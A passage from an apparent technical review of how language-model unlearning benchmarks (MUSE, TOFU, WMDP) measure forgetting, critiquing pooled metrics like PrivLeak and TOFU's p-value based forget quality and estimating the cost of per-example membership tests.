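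A forget set of a few dozen documents could therefore pass the control before unlearning even if no single document did. A chance-level score after unlearning would then be informative, but only about the set as a whole. Losses left too low on some documents could offset losses pushed too high on others, as under SCRUB's stopping rule.

The test also needs a good reference model. A reference trained with a different data order achieved 92% of the exact counterpart's advantage over chance. Training such a reference is practical for mid-training data, because that stage uses only about 1% of the model's training tokens, but a developer who can repeat the stage can also leave the unwanted documents out of it. For documents from the first 4 trillion tokens, building a comparable reference would require repeating nearly all of the training. Evaluators who can't do that have to rely on the scores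 that take little compute, which barely detect a document seen once even when nobody has tried to remove it.

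## Whether language model unlearning benchmarks repeated the weakness

Researchers usually test unlearning methods for language models on public benchmarks, which supply the data, models and metrics. *OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025) describes TOFU, MUSE and WMDP as the three most cited and most used. TOFU and MUSE repeat a weakness of the early image tests by pooling the scores of all the deleted examples. But both also compare the unlearned model with one trained without those examples, and almost every method that the benchmarks' creators tried failed their tests. WMDP measures hazardous knowledge rather than traces of particular records, and its main problem is different.

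### Membership leakage from news and books

In *MUSE*, Lee, Huang and colleagues (2024) set two tasks. In News, the forget set is about 0.8 million tokens of BBC articles, chosen at random from the same collection as the retained and held-out articles. In Books, the forget set is the Harry Potter novels and the retain set comes from a fan wiki. For each task, they fine-tuned one 7-billion-parameter model on the forget and retain sets and another on the retain set alone. The second is the retrained reference, which is practical to train because the forget set entered the model only through fine-tuning.

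MUSE scores the unlearned model on how much of the deleted text it reproduces, how well it answers questions about that text, and how much it leaks about membership. The membership score, PrivLeak, uses Min-K% Prob, the population-level attack based on a passage's least likely words. The evaluator measures the attack's AUC for separating the forget set from held-out text, once on the unlearned model and once on the retrained one, and computes

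$$\text{PrivLeak} = \frac{\text{AUC}_{\text{unlearned}} - \text{AUC}_{\text{retrained}}}{\text{AUC}_{\text{retrained}}}.$$

A score of zero means the two AUCs match, and a method passes if its score is between −5% and 5%. On News, the retrained model's AUC was 0.47. Gradient ascent with further training on the retain set scored 108.1%, so the AUC after unlearning must have been about 0.98 (0.47 × 2.081).

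A membership attack that recognises training data normally has an AUC near 1, but Lee and colleagues report an AUC near 0 on the original model and take it as confirmation that the attack works. Their AUC is therefore the chance that the attack rates a random deleted passage as less likely to be training data than a random held-out one. A negative PrivLeak means too little unlearning, and a positive one means too much. With the AUC in the usual direction, the original model would score about +88% instead of −99.8%, so anyone who reimplements the metric could easily reverse its meaning.

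The table gives PrivLeak for both tasks. The last column shows how well the model still answered questions about the retained news articles, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Model | PrivLeak, News | PrivLeak, Books | Retained knowledge, News |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | −99.8% | −57.5% | 55.2 |
| Retrained | 0% | 0% | 55.0 |
| Gradient ascent | 5.2% | −25.0% | 0 |
| Gradient ascent, with training on the retain set | 108.1% | −26.5% | 27.3 |
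| Gradient ascent, with retain-set outputs kept near the original's | −96.1% | −40.2% | 44.8 |
| NPO | 24.4% | −24.3% | 0 |
| NPO, with training on the retain set | 105.8% | −30.8% | 40.5 |
| NPO, with retain-set outputs kept near the original's | −95.8% | −43.5% | 45.4 |
| Task vector | −99.8% | −57.5% | 55.8 |
| Who's Harry Potter | 109.6% | 56.5% | 28.3 |

(*Who's Harry Potter* lowers the probability of words that become more likely when a copy of the model trains further on the forget set. Lee and colleagues label its News result as under-unlearning, but by their own convention 109.6% is over-unlearning.)

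None of the eight methods passed on either task. According to the abstract, one algorithm avoided severe leakage. This presumably refers to plain gradient ascent on News, whose PrivLeak of 5.2% was just outside the limit. But that model could no longer answer any questions about the retained articles. An attacker can learn little about any article, deleted or not, from a model that no longer works, so the low PrivLeak isn't evidence of careful forgetting.

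These failures are good evidence even though the attack is simple, because a stronger attack could only have found more leakage. On News, the random split also rules out a difference in date or topic between the deleted and held-out articles. However, the researchers used one learning rate for gradient ascent, NPO and their variants, and stopped each run when the model's accuracy on retained questions fell below the retrained model's, or after ten epochs. Better settings might have brought some methods closer to retraining.

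PrivLeak also revealed failures that the other scores did not. NPO with training on the retain set had a PrivLeak of 105.8%, which shows that the deleted articles had become conspicuous. Its score for reproducing deleted news text would alone suggest very thorough forgetting, at 1.2 compared with 20.8 for the retrained model.

Passing MUSE's membership-inference test would be much weaker evidence than failing it. In the News control, the attack separated articles to be deleted from held-out articles almost perfectly before unlearning. But on image classifiers, the shared-rule attack also did about as well as U-LiRA before unlearning and fell behind only afterwards.

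Suppose unlearning leaves 53% of the deleted articles more familiar than every held-out article and makes the other 47% look less familiar than every held-out one. The backwards AUC is then 0.47 and PrivLeak is zero. Yet an attacker could identify every deleted article by flagging both extremes, using the same two cutoffs for every article. Plotting the scores, as Lee and colleagues did for some methods, would reveal this pattern, but later papers copy a single number into their tables, which would not show it.

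### A p-value as a measure of forgetting

In *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 to invent 200 authors and write 20 question-answer pairs about each, so that no model could have learned the facts elsewhere. They then fine-tuned language models on all 4,000 pairs. The forget set covers 2, 10 or 20 of the invented authors, or 40, 200 or 400 pairs. A *retain model*, fine-tuned only on the other authors, serves as the reference.

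For each question $q$, the evaluator compares the probability of the right answer with that of five wrong ones. One question asks which genre an invented novelist mainly writes in. The right answer is historical fiction, and a wrong one keeps the same sentence but says romance. The *truth ratio* is

$$R = \frac{\frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5} P(\hat a_i \mid q)^{1/|\hat a_i|}}{P(\tilde a \mid q)^{1/|\tilde a|}},$$

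where $\hat a_1, \dots, \hat a_5$ are the wrong answers, $\tilde a$ is a paraphrase of the right one, and $|a|$ is an answer's length in tokens. The exponents prevent long answers from scoring lower just because they are long. The paraphrase is there because fine-tuning makes the exact wording of the training answer unusually likely. If the model gives the paraphrase 0.4 and the wrong answers 0.1 on average, after adjusting for length, the ratio is 0.25, which suggests that it knows the fact. A ratio near 1 suggests that it doesn't.

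Comparing answers to the same question removes some of the variation between questions, since an unusual name makes all six answers less likely. The rest remains when the evaluator pools the truth ratios of all forget-set questions for each model and compares the unlearned model with the retain model using a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test. The test compares the share of questions below each possible truth ratio in the two models and takes the largest gap. It converts that gap into a *p-value*, the probability of a gap at least as large if both sets of ratios were random samples from the same distribution. TOFU reports the p-value as *forget quality* and treats a high one as strong forgetting.

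The test uses only the two collections of values, without regard to which question each value came from. The following truth ratios are invented.

| Question | Retain model | Unlearned model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 1.2 | 1.0 |

Both columns contain the same five numbers, so the gap is zero and the p-value is 1, the best possible forget quality. But the unlearned model's ratio is wrong for every question. If new training runs changed each ratio by only about 0.05, a per-example test could easily distinguish the two models on all five questions. PrivLeak has the same limitation because swapping scores among the deleted passages doesn't change the AUC.

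A comparison in the TOFU paper also shows how much the test can overlook. Maini and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B and the much smaller Phi-1.5 on the same 90% of the fictitious authors, then compared the models' truth ratios on those authors and got a p-value of 0.90. They present this as reassurance that models with the same training data get similar distributions, which is a useful property. But two such different models are unlikely to agree closely on every question.

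The p-value also depends heavily on the number of questions. The next table applies the standard formula for the test to TOFU's three forget-set sizes.

| Largest gap between the two models | 40 questions | 200 questions | 400 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 percentage points | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.70 |
| 10 percentage points | 0.99 | 0.27 | 0.04 |
| 25 percentage points | 0.16 | below 0.001 | below 0.001 |

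A 10-point gap between the unlearned model and the retain model gives an almost perfect forget quality with 40 questions but fails the usual 0.05 threshold with 400, because 40 questions are too few to rule out chance. *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* (2024) reports a forget quality of 0.99 on the smallest forget set and describes it as close to the upper bound of 1.0. On 40 questions, that score corresponds to a gap of about 10 points. The method may well have worked, but the p-value doesn't show that the unlearned model matches the retain model. To support that claim, the paper would need to report the gap with a range of uncertainty and show that even the top of the range is small enough.

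The standard formula also assumes two independent samples, but TOFU tests both models on the same questions. A question that is hard for one model is probably hard for the other, so their results resemble each other more than independent samples would. This makes the test easier to pass than the 0.05 threshold suggests.

Nearly all the unlearned models in TOFU failed its own test. Maini and colleagues tried gradient ascent alone, gradient ascent combined with training on the retain set, gradient ascent that kept retain-set outputs close to the original model's, and training the model to answer "I don't know". On the smallest forget set, none of these methods reached a p-value of 0.05, even after ten epochs. For Phi-1.5, every p-value was below 0.001, which with 40 questions requires a gap of more than 40 points. On larger forget sets, some methods reached a high forget quality, but the resulting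 models were unusable.

### When the target is knowledge

Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, wanted to know whether unlearning could stop a model from helping someone build a weapon. They wrote multiple-choice questions about biology, cybersecurity and chemistry that leave out the most dangerous details. Each has four options, so guessing scores 25%. They report 4,157 questions, while Dorna and colleagues report 3,668 for the benchmark they use. An unlearning method does well if accuracy on these questions falls while accuracy on MMLU, a general knowledge test, stays high.

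For unlearning, the researchers collected biology papers and documents from GitHub on related subjects. Their method, CUT, pushes the model's internal activations on these texts in the direction that separates a prompt calling the model a novice in the subject from one calling it an expert. It also keeps the activations on ordinary text close to the original model's. RMU, the version that later papers use, pushes the activations on the collected texts towards a random vector instead. These are the results for Zephyr-7B, an open model.

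| Model | Biology questions | Cybersecurity questions | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 65.5% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| SCRUB | 45.2% | 38.4% | 53.7% |
| CUT | 29.3% | 24.9% | 57.0% |

WMDP has no membership test and no retrained reference, but its weakness resembles that of a failed membership attack, because an evaluator who fails to extract knowledge in one way may conclude that it is gone. Li and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy alone doesn't show full removal, since a model may retain knowledge that its answers don't reveal, and they ran two further checks. They trained linear classifiers on the model's internal activations to pick the right option, and these did only slightly better than guessing. They also ran an automated search for prompts that would extract an answer. The search succeeded within 50 steps on the original version of a larger model, Yi-34B, and failed after 2,500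 steps on the unlearned version, but they tried only one biology question and one cybersecurity question.

Both checks give lower bounds on what the model knows, just as an attack's success gives a lower bound on leakage. Dorna and colleagues note that later studies often recovered knowledge that a model had supposedly unlearned.

Without a reference, it is also unclear what accuracy to aim for. A model never trained on the hazardous papers might still answer some of the questions from general biology, so its accuracy could be above 25%. CUT greatly reduced accuracy on MMLU's virology and computer security questions, which suggests that it removed more than the hazardous material. A score far below 25% would be a bad sign, because a model that picks the right option only 10% of the time must have some information about which option is right, and someone who noticed the pattern could use it.

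U-LiRA wouldn't fix these problems. It could estimate whether one paper on viruses had been in the training data, but removing every trace of that paper might leave all of the model's answers unchanged. A closer equivalent would be to search for the most effective prompt for each question separately, after confirming that the same search works on the original model.

### Testing the metrics themselves

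Dorna and colleagues put the three benchmarks into one software package and tested 12 of the metrics used to measure forgetting. Their experiments use a Llama model with 1 billion parameters and TOFU's largest forget set. They first tested whether each metric can distinguish models that know the 400 facts from models that don't. They trained 30 models on the facts in various forms, such as question-answer pairs, paraphrases and short biographies, and another 30 on similar text without the facts. The first column of the table below gives each metric's AUC for separating the two groups.

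They then tested whether a good result survives changes to an unlearned model. *Quantization* stores the weights with fewer bits, here four, to save memory. It adds no knowledge, so a metric of remaining knowledge shouldn't rise. If the metric doubles, the score is 0.5. In the *relearning* test, the unlearned model and a retain model each train on the forget set for one epoch. If the metric rises twice as fast for the unlearned model, the score is again 0.5. The researchers included only models that had kept at least 80% of their usefulness and had already passed as unlearned on the metric being tested.

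| Metric | Separates models | After quantization | After relearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction strength | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.68 |
| Truth ratio | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.43 |
| Attack on the loss | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| Min-K% Prob | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| Min-K%++ | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.40 |

(Extraction strength measures how little of an answer the model needs to see before it completes the rest correctly. Min-K%++ is a refinement of Min-K% Prob. The truth ratio here is a modified version that rises with knowledge.)

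Dorna and colleagues conclude that membership attacks detect knowledge well but aren't robust, and advise against relying on them alone. The attacks' poor quantization scores matter most for judging whether a model that passes has forgotten. If a model passes a membership test but its score roughly doubles when its weights are merely rounded, the information was probably still in the weights. Such a jump is evidence of false passes that doesn't come from a per-example attack.

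The attacks may have been right both times, if the information could be extracted from the unlearned model only after its weights were rounded. That would protect the information from an outsider who can only query the original unlearned model, but it would not support a developer's claim to have removed the information. The quantization result covers only models unlearned with a low learning rate, the setting in which quantization most easily undoes unlearning.

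The high scores in the first column were measured on models that had either trained on the facts or never seen them. None had gone through unlearning, so the scores don't show that the attacks can find incomplete unlearning. Each metric also combined evidence from 400 questions to classify a whole model, so it could separate the two groups easily and still miss uneven unlearning.

### What happens without the membership scores

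Dorna and colleagues also compared eight unlearning methods by combining three scores. The first rises as the model loses knowledge of the forget set, the second measures usefulness, and the third, the privacy score, measures how closely the results of four membership attacks match those on a retain model. SimNPO, a version of NPO that needs no frozen copy of the original model, came first. GradDiff, which combines gradient ascent with training on the retain set, came last, with a privacy score of 0.003 out of 1.

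Without the privacy score, GradDiff rose from last place to first and SimNPO fell to sixth. GradDiff had destroyed the most knowledge, and neither remaining score penalised it for removing too much. The retain model, which is the reference for perfect unlearning, had a forgetting score of 0.31 and a usefulness score of 0.99, which have a harmonic mean of 0.47. (The published table shows 0.58, which appears to be carried over from the three-part score.) Six of the eight methods scored higher than the retain model, so this ranking doesn't measure how closely methods match it.

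These four membership attacks all use a shared rule, so they may miss a lot, but they keep a benchmark from rewarding methods that destroy the model. Dropping them because they are weak would make the ranking worse.

The researchers left out the membership scores when choosing each method's settings, because those scores require a retain model and never-seen examples from the same distribution, which a real developer wouldn't have. Instead, they tried up to 27 settings per method and kept the one with the best combination of forgetting and usefulness. This is a fair imitation of a developer's position, but it favours settings that over-unlearn, which the privacy score then penalises. GradDiff's 0.003 therefore reflects tuning for maximum forgetting, and gentler settings might have matched the retain model better.

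### What recent method papers report

*Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) calls TOFU the "de facto testbed" for unlearning in language models, but a paper can use the benchmark without its comparison to the retain model. In *EvoMU*, Batorski and Swoboda (2026) had a language model propose and refine loss functions for unlearning. They report three measures of forgetting on TOFU and rank methods on each from the highest score down, even when a score exceeds that of the retain model, the reference for perfect unlearning. On the middle-sized forget set, their method scored 1.00, 0.99 and 0.97, while the retain model scored 0.61, 0.85 and 0.93. They don't report forget quality, which would be lower if these higher scores came with truth ratios unlike the retain model's.

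On MUSE News, the same paper reports a PrivLeak of 4.38%, within the 5% limit that all eight methods missed in 2024. The model also reproduced about as much deleted text as the retrained model. But it scored 51.24 on questions about the deleted articles, compared with 33.32 for the retrained model, so it still held much of what it had learned from them. The PrivLeak result shows only that Min-K% Prob ranked deleted articles against held-out ones much as it did on the retrained model.

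Batorski and Swoboda tested 65 candidate losses in each search and used the benchmark's evaluation to choose among them. Trying this many makes it easier to find one that scores well without making the model forget more thoroughly. When they applied the loss found on TOFU unchanged to MUSE News, PrivLeak was −99.78%, about the same as with no unlearning. They attribute this to the different kind of text in MUSE and argue that each task needs its own loss. That is plausible, but the result also shows that success on one benchmark is weak evidence about leakage on another.

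Papers that use WMDP generally treat lower accuracy as better. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026), for example, compares its method with RMU by accuracy on the biology and cybersecurity questions, alongside MMLU. In *KUDA*, Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) define the goal of unlearning as making a model behave like one retrained without the forget set. They summarise forgetting on both MUSE and WMDP with a combined "knowledge removal degree" and claim near-complete removal. WMDP has no retrained model for comparison, so an accuracy near 25% can show that a model fails the test but not that it behaves like a retrained one.

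### What a per-example benchmark would cost

None of the three benchmarks includes a per-example attack, and neither does the list of metrics in *OpenUnlearning*. U-LiRA+ and RULI run such attacks on fine-tuned language models, but they are audits separate from the benchmarks.

Maini and colleagues considered testing with many copies of the model but rejected the idea as infeasible, given what language models cost to train. They cite the guidelines of the 2023 unlearning competition, which called for more than 500 copies. That many copies would be infeasible to pre-train, but TOFU tests only fine-tuning, which takes 625 weight updates (five epochs over 4,000 short question-answer pairs, in batches of 32).

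Such experiments now take less compute. Dorna and colleagues report a 15-minute turnaround for an experiment with their smallest TOFU model, and they published more than 450 models. At 15 minutes each, fine-tuning 64 models on all the authors and 64 on the retain set alone would take about 32 hours on one GPU. A benchmark's maintainers could do this once and release the models. Anyone with a new method would then run it on the 64 models trained on all the authors and, for each question, compare their truth ratios with those of the retain-only models. If each unlearning run also took 15 minutes, this would add 16 hours per method. By comparison, each of Batorski and Swoboda's searches took 10 to 20 hours on two GPUs.

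This version would test only whether unlearned models match retrained ones. To test whether an outsider can pick out deleted authors, the maintainers would also need to randomize which authors each model trains on, so that the same author is deleted from some models and was never in the training data of others. That requires more models, but Dorna and colleagues have already generated extra authors to use as unseen examples. Doing the same for MUSE would take much more compute, because its models have 7 billion parameters and its News task alone uses about 2.4 million tokens of training text.

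A benchmark meant only to rank methods may not need per-example tests if pooled and per-example attacks rank language model methods as similarly as they ranked image methods in Hayes and colleagues' experiments. The additional computation is worthwhile when a method has passed the pooled tests and its developers want to claim that particular records are gone. Few methods have passed the pooled tests so far, so maintainers could avoid most of the additional computation by running the per-example test only on those that do.
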